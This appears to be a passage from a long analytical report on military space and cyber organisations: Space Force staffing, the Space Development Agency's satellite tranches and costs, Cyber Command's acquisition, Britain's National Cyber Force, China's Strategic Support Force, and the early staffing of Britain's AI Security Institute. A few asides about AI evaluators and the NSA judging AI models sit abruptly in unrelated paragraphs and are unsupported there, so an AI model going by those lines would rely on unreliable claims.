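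The service filled operational jobs first. Its main operational command was 21 per cent short, the training command 35 per cent, and the headquarters that serve the combatant commands 54 per cent. Those headquarters plan how a regional commander would use satellites in a war, and in 2025 GAO had already criticised the service for not analysing the risk of leaving posts there empty. The training command was also worried about its own headquarters, and RAND, a research organisation, studied how many people that headquarters needed. A shortage there slows the supply of trained people to every other unit, though it is easy to overlook at first.

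These percentages are less precise than they look because the Space Force does not know how many people it needs. Some units still use staffing targets from Air Force Space Command. An Air Force agency can recalculate them, but each study takes six to 24 months, and several units had new missions or a new structure by the time their studies were finished. The agency's methods also suit the Air Force better, because the agency can compare dozens of Air Force squadrons that maintain similar aircraft, while many Space Force squadrons are the only one of their type.

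By July 2026 the agency had completed five studies for the Space Force. A cyber squadron needed 154 people, up from a target of 104, and the component headquarters for Space Command needed 385, up from 270. The other three units needed fewer than their targets, including the former Army battalion, which went from 363 to 315. The old targets totaled 1,252 people and the new ones 1,250. Five units are too few to represent the service, but in this group the people were badly distributed even though the total was almost right. Moving posts between units might remove some of the shortage.

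GAO recommended a strategic workforce plan and a proper method for setting these targets, and the Pentagon agreed. Officials had intended to write such a plan, but the more urgent work of running the service kept delaying it. After six years, the headquarters still had not worked out how large the service should be.

### What independence changed

The clearest gain from independence is control over careers. A space officer in the Air Force competed for promotion in a service run mainly by pilots. The Space Force has its own promotion process, its own chief and five military career fields, all related to space. Since late 2024, all its new officers have taken a course covering operations, intelligence, cyber, engineering and acquisition before they specialise. The Air Force had been free to create something similar since 2001 but did not. Independence also put most of the Army's and Navy's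 communications satellite work under the same service as the Air Force's, which a reform inside the Air Force could not have done.

Growth in the service's budget and satellite fleet is weaker evidence. The budget was $15 billion in 2020, and the number of satellites it controls has risen from 225 to 515, according to Defense One. Having a chief to argue for space probably helped, but launches were also getting cheaper, and China and Russia gave any administration a reason to spend more on satellites. Much of the planned increase is for Trump's missile-defence programme, Golden Dome, which would have needed satellites whoever operated them. The Space Development Agency, which now supplies many of the new satellites, began work in March 2019, before the Space Force existed.

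Independence has helped the Space Force least with the support services that the Air Force still provides. The 7,296 Air Force staff who support the Space Force fill only 78 per cent of the posts required. A squadron at one launch base closed one of its six fire stations because it lacked staff. It could no longer meet national fire safety standards, and covering a launch left the rest of the base exposed. Air Force officials told GAO that low funding for base support might date back to Air Force Space Command. The Space Force inherited the shortage, and its officials say they have little influence over the department's decisions about it.

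To avoid duplication, Congress told the Space Force to rely on the Air Force. This was sensible because a service of its size could not run its own bases without growing considerably. But the agreement between the two services, which dates from May 2021, lacks detail. They signed it again in October 2024 without major changes, although launches had increased and staffing had not kept up.

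## How Cyber Command and the Space Force buy technology

The Space Force relies on the Air Force for firefighters and doctors, but it buys its own satellites. Cyber Command has had less control over its equipment, because the Army and the Air Force bought most of the software its teams use. Both have tried to avoid the Pentagon's usual purchasing process, which is thorough but slow.

### From requirement to acceptance

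When the Navy wants a new destroyer, officers write a requirement stating what the ship must do. Under the traditional system, a joint council of senior officers has to approve it. A programme office compares designs, estimates the cost and asks for money, usually at least two years before it can spend any. At a series of milestones, a senior official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the programme may move on to development and then to production. The builder tests the ship, independent testers try it in realistic conditions, and the Navy accepts it if it performs as promised.

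These checks make sense for a ship, which costs billions, serves for decades and is expensive to redesign once the hull is finished. But programmers can change software in a day, and users often learn what they need only by trying an early version. A tool for breaking into a network may stop working when the target installs an update, so a requirement written three years ago may describe a target that no longer exists.

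Satellites have some of the same problems as ships. Engineers can send new software to a satellite, but they cannot replace its sensor. Military satellites in the highest common orbit last 14 years on average, according to GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025). Users therefore rarely get a new one, so they tend to ask for too much. The Space Based Infrared System, which warns of missile launches, cost 261 per cent more than the original estimate, and its first satellite went up nine years late.

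The Pentagon has created faster ways to buy technology. The "middle tier" pathway skips the usual requirements process and aims to field a working prototype within five years. Software has a separate pathway, and agreements called "other transactions" free companies from most procurement regulations. Congress built the fiscal 2026 defence act around a bill to speed up how the Pentagon sets requirements and buys, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025).

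### Satellites in batches

In March 2019 the Pentagon set up the Space Development Agency (SDA) outside the Air Force organisation, now called Space Systems Command, that bought most military satellites. SDA's job was to put hundreds of fairly cheap satellites into low orbit. The older missile-warning satellites are few and stay above fixed points on the Earth, which makes them easy targets. If an enemy destroys one satellite out of 400, the others can cover most of the gap. Congress moved SDA into the Space Force in 2022, but the agency kept much of its freedom to choose how it buys.

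SDA's tracking satellites detect the heat of missiles, and its transport satellites relay the data by laser and radio. The agency buys them in batches called tranches, signs contracts for a new batch about every two years, and plans to replace each satellite after about five years. Companies compete for each batch and build the satellites for a fixed price, so they generally bear the risk of cost overruns. Tranche 0 was a demonstration with 28 planned satellites. Tranche 1, with 165, was supposed to be the first that commanders could use in operations.

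The table compares planned and actual first launches, using dates from GAO and later news reports.

| Batch | Planned first launch | Actual first launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche 0 | September 2022 | April 2023 | 7 months |
| Tranche 1, transport | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
| Tranche 1, tracking | April 2025 | None by mid-July 2026 | More than a year |

SDA blamed supply chains for much of the delay. When the first 21 Tranche 1 satellites launched, the agency expected users to benefit within four to six months (Albon, 2025, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*). A second launch followed in October 2025. In March 2026, SDA announced a pause in launches to deal with technical problems, according to the trade publication Payload. Launches resumed in July with 21 more transport satellites. In-orbit checks of the Tranche 1 satellites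 had started slowly, but by August, checks of the satellites launched in July were going much faster (Jewett, 2026, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*).

A one-year delay is short compared with the nine years of the older missile-warning programme. But a launch date is an incomplete measure of progress, because a satellite is useful only when it can send data to the people who need it. SDA began launching Tranche 1 before it had finished testing the ground system, accepting that it might discover some defects in orbit.

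### The price of a satellite

The averages below use the contract values and satellite numbers in GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The prices include each company's own ground equipment and software but not launches.

| Satellites | Number | Contract value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, Tranches 0 to 2 | 101 | $4.71 billion | $46.6 million |
| Transport, Tranches 0 and 1 | 146 | $2.07 billion | $14.2 million |
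| Transport "Alpha", Tranche 2 | 100 | $1.33 billion | $13.3 million |
| Transport "Beta", Tranche 2 | 90 | $2.06 billion | $22.9 million |
| Transport "Gamma", Tranche 2 | 10 | $0.17 billion | $17.0 million |
| Tracking, Tranche 3 | 72 | $3.5 billion | $48.6 million |

These prices are well below what the Pentagon used to pay for satellites. SDA also expected them to fall as it bought more, but they have not clearly done so. Excluding the shared ground system, the average satellite cost $23.5 million in Tranche 0, $22.3 million in Tranche 1 and $23.7 million in Tranche 2, although the batches grew from 28 satellites to 254. The share of expensive tracking satellites also fell, so the average should have dropped even if the price of each type had stayed the same.

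The Pentagon's cost analysts offered an explanation in 2023. Workers get faster when they build the same thing repeatedly, but SDA changes the design with every batch, so the companies have to start learning again. The agency gets newer technology but loses some of the savings of mass production.

Because the satellites are short-lived, the Pentagon must also keep paying to replace them. A constellation of 400 would need 80 replacements a year, which would cost about $1.9 billion at $23.5 million each, excluding launches. The analysts put the total cost at $112.5 billion or more through 2040. GAO found that the Pentagon still had no reliable estimate, partly because SDA had asked companies for little data on their actual costs. In its call for bids on Tranche 3 tracking satellites, SDA asked for such data every year.

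### Contracts before results

The whole design depends on lasers. A laser can carry 10 to 40 times as much data as radio, in a beam about a thousand times narrower, which makes it hard to intercept. The beam is also hard to aim, and two satellites in different orbits may have only minutes to establish a link, hold it and pass on their data before they lose line of sight.

Tranche 0 was the chance to test whether this worked. GAO identified eight abilities that the contracts were meant to demonstrate, such as linking satellites from different makers and sending data between orbits. By December 2024, SpaceX had demonstrated three of them and York Space Systems one, while Lockheed Martin and L3Harris had demonstrated none. SpaceX and York later linked their satellites to each other, but both used laser terminals from the same supplier, so the link did little to show whether different suppliers'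 terminals would work together.

SDA had already signed contracts worth about $9.5 billion for Tranches 1 and 2 before any company had demonstrated the required laser abilities in space. The two-year cycle made this almost unavoidable. SDA ordered Tranche 0 in 2020 and launched the first satellites in April 2023. The first company to link two of its own satellites took about 11 months to do so, and by then SDA had ordered Tranche 1 and much of Tranche 2. Tranche 3, which SDA began ordering in 2025, was the first whose contracts could take full account of the results.

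SDA argues that regular orders attract companies and let it respond quickly to new threats. If satellites are cheap and last only five years, a flawed batch may do less harm than a ten-year wait for a perfect one. This argument is reasonable for a 28-satellite experiment but weaker for two batches that together cost more than $10 billion, particularly when the companies that learn the lessons may leave. SpaceX, which had demonstrated the most with its lasers, chose not to take part in Tranches 1 and 2. Another supplier changed customers between batches, and its old contract prevented it from sharing everything it had learned.

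SDA told GAO that the Tranche 0 satellites had tracked a short-range ballistic missile and connected a NATO data network to ships and aircraft. But an operator had to tell the satellite when to start recording. Because there were few ground stations and no working laser network, the data took days to reach the ground, long after a missile would have landed.

### Writing down what to buy

The agency's most expensive misunderstanding was over the ground system. SDA expected its contractor, General Dynamics Mission Systems, to make the whole network work together, including the separate control systems of five satellite contracts. The company thought it had agreed to a smaller job. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitors contractors for the Pentagon, found that the original contract did not spell out the larger role, and partly blamed hurried negotiations.

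The Tranche 1 ground contract was worth $325 million in May 2022. By July 2024 the estimate from the contractor, General Dynamics, had reached nearly $445 million, an increase of 37 per cent. This contract, unlike those for the satellites, reimbursed the company's costs, so the government bore most of the risk. General Dynamics had also planned to reuse existing software that turned out to break the Pentagon's security rules, and its estimate for that part of the work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

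SDA had a similar misunderstanding with Raytheon, despite a fixed price. The company won a contract for seven extra tracking satellites in February 2023, but within the year it asked to end the contract. It had not allowed for the software a satellite needs to keep working on its own when it loses contact with the ground. SDA accepted two studies in place of the seven satellites.

SDA also relied on companies to judge their own technology. The Pentagon rates readiness on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. In July 2024 SDA used contractors' information to rate the Tranche 1 satellites at 7 and the Tranche 2 satellites at 8, although Tranche 2 was further behind in design. That June, the schedules of both Tranche 1 tracking contractors showed they would miss their launch dates, yet a month later SDA told GAO that launches were on time. An AI evaluator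 that accepted developers' own ratings would likewise risk passing on optimistic figures.

Future users might have caught some of these problems. SDA has a Warfighter Council, where combatant commands are supposed to help choose what each batch will do. Officials from three commands told GAO that SDA mostly used the meetings to present decisions it had already made. Some Pentagon officials said the updates they could get came from SDA's LinkedIn posts.

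### Space Systems Command and the plan to dissolve SDA

The Space Force was created partly to fix fragmented buying, but SDA's independence left it with two organisations buying systems for the same mission. While SDA bought tracking satellites for low orbit, Space Systems Command worked on missile-warning satellites for higher ones. They also developed different laser standards. SDA's carries 2.5 gigabits a second, partly because of military encryption rules and partly to keep terminals affordable. Space Systems Command's is meant for higher orbits and carries up to 20 gigabits a second. There are good technical reasons for each, but two terminals can connect only if their signals are compatible, so the Space Force may need extra equipment to join the networks.

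SDA also had management trouble. Its director returned in April 2025 after a three-month review, while the Air Force was finishing another review of the agency's culture (Albon, 2025, *Space Development Agency director reinstated after three-month review*).

In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee published a draft defence bill that would repeal the laws establishing both SDA and the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, a smaller organisation that also buys equipment quickly. Their work would pass to portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee all the programmes for one type of mission, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Panel Proposes Eliminating SDA, Space RCO*. The Senate committee included a similar provision in June. The Air Force had already begun to put the organisations under shared leadership. On 19 May it gave SDA's acting director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, a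 second job as the executive for missile warning and tracking, according to ISS Tracker's *House Armed Services draft bill eliminates SDA, Space RCO as separate entities*. Other executives would take over some of SDA's programmes.

Supporters of abolishing SDA say that its methods have spread through the Space Force, which therefore no longer needs a separate agency. The Pentagon wants to copy those methods across the whole department, according to DefenseScoop's *Draft NDAA would dissolve Space Development Agency, Rapid Capabilities Office* (2026). Analysts quoted in Defense Daily's *Proposed Elimination of SDA And Space RCO Faces Opposition* warn that abolition may backfire. SDA and the Space RCO have employed 400 to 500 people, who did not know what would happen to their jobs.

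The disagreement depends on whether SDA's speed came from legal exemptions, which the new executives can also have, or from a small staff who could decide quickly. If it came from the staff, the Space Force could lose that speed by scattering them. Vincent (2026) reported in *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future* that SDA still hoped in September to keep some of its decision-making powers.

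### Cyber Command's purchasing powers

Cyber Command started with far less. The defence act for fiscal 2016 first let it buy its own equipment, but only up to $75 million a year. The act also provided for ten full-time acquisition staff, or the money to hire them, with experience in fields such as systems engineering and cost estimation. Ten people could hardly specify, price and test the major systems of a force of about 6,000, so the services remained the main buyers.

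In fiscal 2024, Congress greatly increased Cyber Command's financial power by giving it control over about $2 billion in acquisitions, according to *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2025). But controlling this budget does not necessarily mean that the command runs the programmes it funds.

If Cyber Command wants the Air Force to change a data system so that it works with an Army tool, the command can budget for the change. But an Air Force programme office manages the contract, and an official outside the command decides whether the system is ready for its next stage. In April 2026 Rudd told senators that the Pentagon was still working to give the command that power, called milestone decision authority, over the main programmes that the services run for it.

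### The Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture

Those programmes belong to the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, a plan that Cyber Command drew up in 2019 to make its separate systems work together. It has six components:

- Unified Platform, which stores and analyses data from operations
- Joint Cyber Command and Control, which shows commanders what their teams are doing
- the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, where teams practise
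- the Joint Common Access Platform, which provides the infrastructure for operations
- tools for carrying out operations
- sensors for collecting data

An operator might use the access platform to reach a foreign server and a tool to copy a file. An analyst would then study the file on Unified Platform while the commander follows the operation on the command-and-control system. If these systems use different data formats, someone has to convert or copy information by hand, perhaps while the enemy is looking for the intruder.

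The services had started most of the programmes before the architecture existed. When GAO examined the architecture in 2020 at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Cyber Command officials called interoperability a "main feature" but had not defined goals for it, Perez reported. The command had created two offices to prioritise purchases but had not assigned them roles and responsibilities by August 2020, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog says Pentagon's effort to 'harmonize' cyber is lacking* (2020).

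A second GAO review, which the Senate also ordered, came out in March 2022. Pentagon policy requires a "value assessment" within a year of a software programme's first delivery, to judge whether the results are worth the money. GAO found that Cyber Command had not realised it was responsible for scheduling these assessments. The command began them once the Pentagon clarified the rule, but still had no measures of what the software achieved in operations. DefenseScoop reported that GAO also raised problems with acquisition staffing.

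By June 2024 Cyber Command was setting up its own programme executive office to coordinate the Army and Air Force programmes. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, saw this as a risky time. It wrote that the command had to build a workforce to take over programme management, write requirements and deliver tested software, all "with limited resources".

The results a year later were poor. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025, so testers had too little data to make even a preliminary judgement about whether it worked or would survive an attack. The services kept releasing new software without enough testing because their test agencies could not keep up with constantly changing programmes. DOT&E approved a test strategy late in the year, and the command chose a lead test organisation.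 Both steps were necessary, but they came about six years after the command introduced the architecture.

### Speed, skill and testing

SDA has moved faster on the problem it was created to solve. It had satellites in orbit four years after it was founded. Cyber Command's suppliers also deliver quickly, since they can update software at any time, but this is weak evidence of progress because the command cannot show that the parts work as a whole.

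SDA probably also had the stronger engineering staff, at least at first. Payload reports that the Space Rapid Capabilities Office has about 200 people, which would leave roughly 200 to 300 of the combined workforce at SDA. SDA's staff wrote a detailed laser standard with advice from industry, and ten general acquisition staff could not have done the same for cyber software. But 200 to 300 people were few for contracts worth $11 billion, and they left much of the work to companies, as with the ground system. Cyber Command depended on contractors less directly, through service programme offices that had many contracts of their own, so it was harder for the command to see what each company was doing.

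SDA also had better independent tests of its most important part, the laser terminals. The Naval Research Laboratory, a government body, checks whether terminals from different companies can connect before they are launched. Its staff warned GAO that a laboratory cannot reproduce every condition in space, so the test cannot replace a demonstration in orbit. Cyber Command's training environment was a realistic place to practise, but the command had no regular test of all its systems together.

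Legal authority to buy is therefore of little use without staff who can specify and test. SDA's exemptions spared it a long approval process, but someone still had to specify the ground contractor's work. Cyber Command had the authority to assess its software but did not know it was responsible for doing so. Staff alone are not enough either. The Air Force had a much larger buying organisation when its missile-warning satellite fell nine years behind schedule. Freedom from the ordinary process can save years, and competent staff make the product more likely to work when it arrives.

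SDA has tried to buy some of the missing skill. In April 2025 it announced a $55 million contract for Science Applications International Corporation to make the Tranche 3 satellites and ground systems work together. A dedicated integrator should help, since nobody was clearly responsible for integration before. SDA will still need its own engineers to judge whether the integrator has done the job well.

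## Britain's National Cyber Force and China's Strategic Support Force

Cyber Command's difficulties might be peculiar to the United States, where four rival services supply its people and Congress writes detailed rules about what it may buy and who may lead it. Britain and China built cyber forces under very different conditions. Britain brought military personnel, intelligence officers and scientists together in a small force that does one kind of work. China put space, cyber and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and radars) into a single organisation and broke it up just over eight years later.

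### A force with two parents

The British government announced the National Cyber Force (NCF) in November 2020. The NCF disrupts the computers and networks of hostile states, terrorists and criminals, for example to stop an extremist group from publishing propaganda. The NCF's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says the force often prefers to make a system unreliable for a period rather than disable it, because an adversary can sometimes replace a disabled system quickly.

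The National Cyber Force grew out of the National Offensive Cyber Programme, in which the military and the intelligence agencies already worked together. Four organisations now supply its staff. GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, contributes intelligence, and the Ministry of Defence contributes people who plan military operations. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) recruits agents and provides clandestine technology, while the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory provides scientists. Defence and intelligence each account for roughly half of the staff, according to a minister's written answer, *National Cyber Force* (Ministry of Defence, 2025). King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber* argues for this mixture on the grounds that expertise is limited and a joint force uses it efficiently.

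The National Cyber Force's commander reports to both the director of GCHQ and the general who runs the military's Cyber and Specialist Operations Command, according to the force's *About us* page. This reverses American dual-hatting, in which one person runs two organisations. The British commander runs only one, but has to satisfy two superiors, who may want different things.

Early on, the technology journalist Ross Kelly reported suggestions that the military and GCHQ would take turns leading the National Cyber Force. The first two commanders roughly fit that pattern. James Babbage had spent nearly 30 years at GCHQ, and his successor, Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, came from the armed forces. Martin (2026) reported in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* that a third commander took over in September 2026. The government had not named this person by mid-November.

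Differences between staff remain under a joint command. In its 2023 paper, the NCF listed the "very different cultures, processes and professional experiences" of its parent organisations among its challenges.

### Who approves an operation

Suppose NCF planners want to wipe a server that a foreign ransomware gang uses, while GCHQ analysts are still reading the gang's messages on it. Both groups may work in the same force, so they can argue about whether to wipe the server before anyone writes a formal plan. The plan then goes through several stages of approval based on its feasibility, benefits and risks, and lawyers advise on it. Ministers authorise the riskier or more novel operations, according to BBC News' *UK's National Cyber Force comes out of the shadows*.

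The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary are jointly accountable for the NCF, though intelligence law seems to favour the Foreign Secretary. The NCF's operations must fall within GCHQ's functions under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, from which the Elcano Royal Institute's *The National Cyber Force* infers that the force should, in theory, answer to the Foreign Secretary. The ransomware case could also involve the Home Secretary if the NCF were helping the National Crime Agency. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer at Royal Holloway, described these arrangements as "parallel lines" in the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025) and said that outsiders could not see how officials coordinated them.

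Under this system, ministers are more likely to hear about a serious conflict between spying and disruption, which a dual-hatted American commander might settle alone. The system is probably also slower. The NCF says its procedures can handle fast operations, but its paper gives no timings.

A judicial commissioner reviews the use of the relevant powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the force. Tim Stevens of King's College London told the joint committee in March 2025 that there was plenty of scrutiny inside government but that public scrutiny was "currently lacking", partly because the Intelligence and Security Committee had not worked well for some time. He, Dwyer and other academics had suggested in 2021 that the National Audit Office, among others, could examine the NCF's effectiveness. GAO's audits of American cyber teams are a good argument for this,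 because they found shortages that the official milestones had hidden.

### Three thousand people by 2030

The NCF is supposed to reach its full strength of 3,000 people by 2030, according to King's College London. That is about half the size of the American Cyber Mission Force in 2018. Dwyer pointed out that 3,000 is fewer than it sounds, because it includes administrators, people who check proposed operations and people who develop the code for breaking into systems.

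Britain's National Cyber Force has struggled to grow. In 2023 The Record reported that it lacked staff because the military and the intelligence agencies were both short of people with the right skills. It was still understaffed in 2025. Ministers refuse to give staff numbers on national security grounds, so the size of the shortfall is secret.

If the intelligence agencies supply half of the 3,000, they need to find 1,500 people. That is about a fifth of GCHQ's workforce, which The Record put at 7,082 in the year to March 2022. MI6 will provide some of them, but GCHQ had more than 200 unfilled posts of its own that year, which it attributed partly to slow hiring and better pay in industry. In another reporting period it recruited 774 people, 68 per cent of its target of 1,131, according to Asia Pacific Security Magazine. GCHQ managers who are short of staff have much the same reason to hold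 on to good analysts as American service chiefs do.

Money seems to be less of an obstacle. The government has committed £5 billion to the NCF through 2030, and its investment includes a permanent headquarters in the village of Samlesbury, Lancashire. Ministers chose the site in 2021, when GCHQ already had an office in nearby Manchester. As of October 2023, the NCF was due to be based in Samlesbury from 2025, according to *National Cyber Force appoints new commander* (Lancashire Business View, 2023). Staff were already working in the building when King Charles opened it on 16 November 2026, according to *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026). Some may have moved in much earlier, so the opening date is a poor measure of any delay.

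The new site should help the NCF recruit in the north-west of England, where it works with universities and schools and offers bursaries, but experienced staff who live near GCHQ's base in Cheltenham may be reluctant to move. The site gives the NCF only limited independence, because the force still relies on GCHQ, MI6 and the Ministry of Defence for what its 2023 paper calls "enablers", much as Cyber Command relies on the NSA for tools and access.

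### Direct entry for cyber specialists

In 2025 the Ministry of Defence began recruiting civilians with digital skills straight into military cyber jobs through a direct-entry scheme. Recruits get about four weeks of basic training instead of the usual ten, followed by three months of specialist training at Shrivenham in Oxfordshire. They don't handle weapons or serve in dangerous places. The starting salary is more than £40,000, with up to £25,000 extra in skills pay, according to The Record's *British military drops basic training to fast track recruitment of ‘cyber warriors’* (2025). Applicants had to be between 18 and 39, and most had to hold British citizenship and no other.

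Cutting six weeks from basic training only slightly reduces the number of staff needed. If the military has 100 of these posts to fill and people stay for three years, including training, it would need about 117 staff with the old course and 112 with the new one. The scheme probably helps more with recruitment, because a programmer who would never sign up for ten weeks of drill and rifle practice might accept four weeks with no rifle practice.

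Four months of training also cannot replace the one to three years that the United States spends training people who carry out live operations inside foreign networks. The British entrants already have some skills but will presumably need more training before they take on the hardest jobs.

The ministry aimed for up to 50 entrants in the first year, and The Stack's *How long does it take to train a military grade cyber operative* put the planned intake at 52. The first group to graduate had 26 men, all from civilian life, according to Forces News' *Vital work, unseen, not unfelt*. All 14 recruits who had come through the Navy's basic course passed. In the Royal Navy's *Cyber recruits complete fast track training* (2025), Commander Alec Harper called the scheme "a good test for future models of lateral entry", which means joining from a civilian career without starting at the lowest rank.

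It is hard to tell whether 26 was a disappointing number or a sensible size for a pilot, but either way the scheme can provide only a small part of the NCF's growth. Some of its graduates defend the military's own networks at Corsham in Wiltshire, and even if all 26 had joined the NCF, they would have made up less than 1 per cent of a 3,000-person force. The NCF also has its own recruitment route. The first entrants have been in post for about a year, too short a time to judge whether the pay will keep them.

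### How GCHQ advises companies

The NCF says as little as possible about its work, but GCHQ's other new cyber body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is open about what it does. Founded in 2016, the NCSC advises businesses and public bodies on protecting their computers and helps them after serious attacks. It replaced several smaller organisations, including CERT UK, the national incident response team, according to ITPro's *The Queen formally opens National Cyber Security Centre*. When it formally opened, it had 700 employees. About half were to work in a new building in central London and the rest in partner organisations such as GCHQ, according to The Royal Family's *The Queen and The Duke visit the National Cyber Security Centre*.

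Suppose GCHQ learns from an intercepted message that criminals are exploiting a flaw in the software hospitals use for remote log-ins. It cannot publish the message without losing the source, but the NCSC can still tell hospitals to install an update that week, and hospitals that find an intruder have a public body to call. Their engineers need no clearance to use the advice.

Companies also have knowledge that the government lacks. The NCSC's *Britain to enter 'new era of online opportunity'* describes a plan to bring in staff from businesses of all sizes, with the companies expected to pay for them. Some of the posts did not require developed vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material. These terms make the scheme faster and cheaper than ordinary recruitment, but a person whose employer still pays the salary may find it awkward to criticise the employer's products.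 AI evaluators such as AISI depend on companies for knowledge too, so they face a similar risk.

GCHQ also has an internal conflict. The NCSC may want companies to fix a flaw that GCHQ uses to read a hostile government's email. GCHQ's director is responsible for both activities, so the public has to trust that the agency weighs them fairly. The NSA's director faces a similar conflict when judging AI models.

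### China's merger

China created its Strategic Support Force (SSF) at the end of 2015, as part of President Xi Jinping's reform of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The SSF had a space department and a network department. The network department became the hub for cyber units from several parts of the PLA, according to CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*. The SSF also took over the base that ran the PLA's joint communications, including its fibre-optic cables and cyber defence, according to NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University. An American equivalent would put the Space Force, the Cyber Mission Force and the Pentagon's main communications networks under one headquarters.

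The military argument for combining them was reasonable. To hit a ship far out at sea, a commander may need a satellite to find it, a network to send its position to a missile unit, and jamming or a cyber attack to blind its defences. If the people who do these jobs train under one headquarters, they should find it easier to act in the right order.

On 19 April 2024 China dissolved the SSF. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) explains that the SSF's space department became the Aerospace Force and its network department became the Cyberspace Force. Xi also set up an Information Support Force, apparently from another part of the SSF. All three now report directly to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that Xi chairs and that controls the armed forces. They rank as "arms", a category separate from the four services (the army, navy, air force and rocket force), according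 to *The PLA’s New Information Support Force* (Mulvaney).

### Why China abolished it

The simplest explanation for the SSF's dissolution is that its headquarters had become an unnecessary layer of command. Leaders of the commission previously had to go through it to reach the cyber or space units and can now deal with those units directly, according to C4ISRNET's *Why China axed the Strategic Support Force and reshuffled the military* (2024). The Strategist's *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024) emphasises the Party's control more than efficiency. But the SSF already reported to the commission, so the Party gained at most a shorter chain of command.

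Poor coordination is a closely related explanation. The merger was supposed to make space, cyber and electronic warfare specialists work together. But by 2024 the SSF contained separate aerospace, cyberspace and information technology forces. Their successors probably kept the same units and missions, according to China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence*. If the forces had never really merged, sharing a headquarters added little.

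*Planned Obsolescence* interprets the same facts more favourably, arguing that the SSF was probably always a temporary home for scattered units until they were developed enough to stand alone. NDU Press, by contrast, describes the dissolution as the only time China has overturned one of Xi's military reforms. The theory of a planned ending would be much stronger if Chinese documents from before 2024 had described the SSF as temporary, because it is easy to call almost any organisation transitional after it has been abolished.

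Corruption is another possibility, since Xi was removing senior officers during this period. Dissolving a headquarters can break up a group of people who protect one another. But Xi could have replaced the commanders and kept the organisation, so corruption would explain the timing better than it explains the new structure.

The headquarters disappeared and the units stayed, which fits each of these explanations, and all of them can be partly true. Outside analysts rely heavily on official announcements, ceremonies and parades. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs a US Air Force institute on Chinese aerospace power, told Defense News that China had kept its plans "pretty well hidden from public view", in remarks that C4ISRNET carried. Analysts would need something like internal inspections or exercise results to choose between the explanations.

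China put space and cyber under one headquarters and later separated them, which is some evidence against combining the two. Its new Cyberspace Force is very weak evidence for creating a separate American cyber service, because nobody outside China can tell whether it works better than the department it replaced.

### Germany's broader branch

Germany combined cyber operations with ordinary IT, military intelligence, mapping and operational communication in a branch called Cyber and Information Domain. The German Ministry of Defence's founding plan moved about 13,700 existing posts into the branch from elsewhere in the armed forces and provided for only about 300 more. The branch provides IT services for the whole military, a task that the American commission wanted to keep out of a Cyber Force. It competes with the army, navy and air force for specialists, and a central personnel office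 largely decides who goes where. The greatest need is in the non-commissioned ranks, according to heise online's *Digital rearmament*. Across the armed forces, 27 per cent of soldiers left or were dismissed during their six-month probation in 2023, according to a Bundestag document (2026). At that rate a unit has to recruit 37 per cent more people than it needs, though the cyber branch's own rate may differ.

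### Different laws and missing numbers

Britain, China and Germany all started mainly with people already doing the work. This was quick but produced few new specialists, and Britain and Germany kept searching for more. Rivalry between four services is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the American shortage, though it may well make the shortage worse. It is unclear from open sources whether China had the same trouble.

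Some features of these designs would be hard to copy. The NCF works partly under GCHQ's legal powers, with warrants and authorisations under British law. Britain chose Babbage, a career intelligence official, to lead the NCF, but Congress would have to change the law before such an official could lead Cyber Command. China could dissolve a major military organisation in a day, whereas a single vote in a Senate committee stopped the American proposal for a Cyber Force. The freedom to reorganise quickly may help China correct mistakes, but it also makes reorganising for bad reasons easier.

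Secrecy makes it impossible to rank the forces by results. Britain withholds the NCF's staff numbers and rarely discusses its operations, because disclosure could help adversaries defend themselves. The NCF's own staff can usually tell whether an operation disabled a server, but they find it much harder to tell whether the server's owner then did less harm.

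## How Britain staffed its AI Security Institute

AISI publishes many of its test results, so outsiders can judge its work more easily than that of the National Cyber Force. AISI also had to recruit most of its specialists from outside government, because the government had almost none to transfer.

AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. They gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

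Access to the prime minister helped with staffing. The Taskforce recruited Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office, to run its civil service side. Few new units in a government department could have got someone that senior within weeks.

### A research team in eleven weeks

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, only one of the science department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher with three years' experience in the field. That was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had more than 50 years of such experience. By the end of October the total was 150 years, and the team's capacity had tripled in seven weeks, according to the Taskforce's second progress report (2023).

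Combined years of experience are an odd measure of a team. Ten people with five years each have the same total as two people with 25 years each, but the ten could run many more tests. The Taskforce still built its team impressively quickly, because it hired people who already had the skills and so avoided the long training that a new American cyber operator needs.

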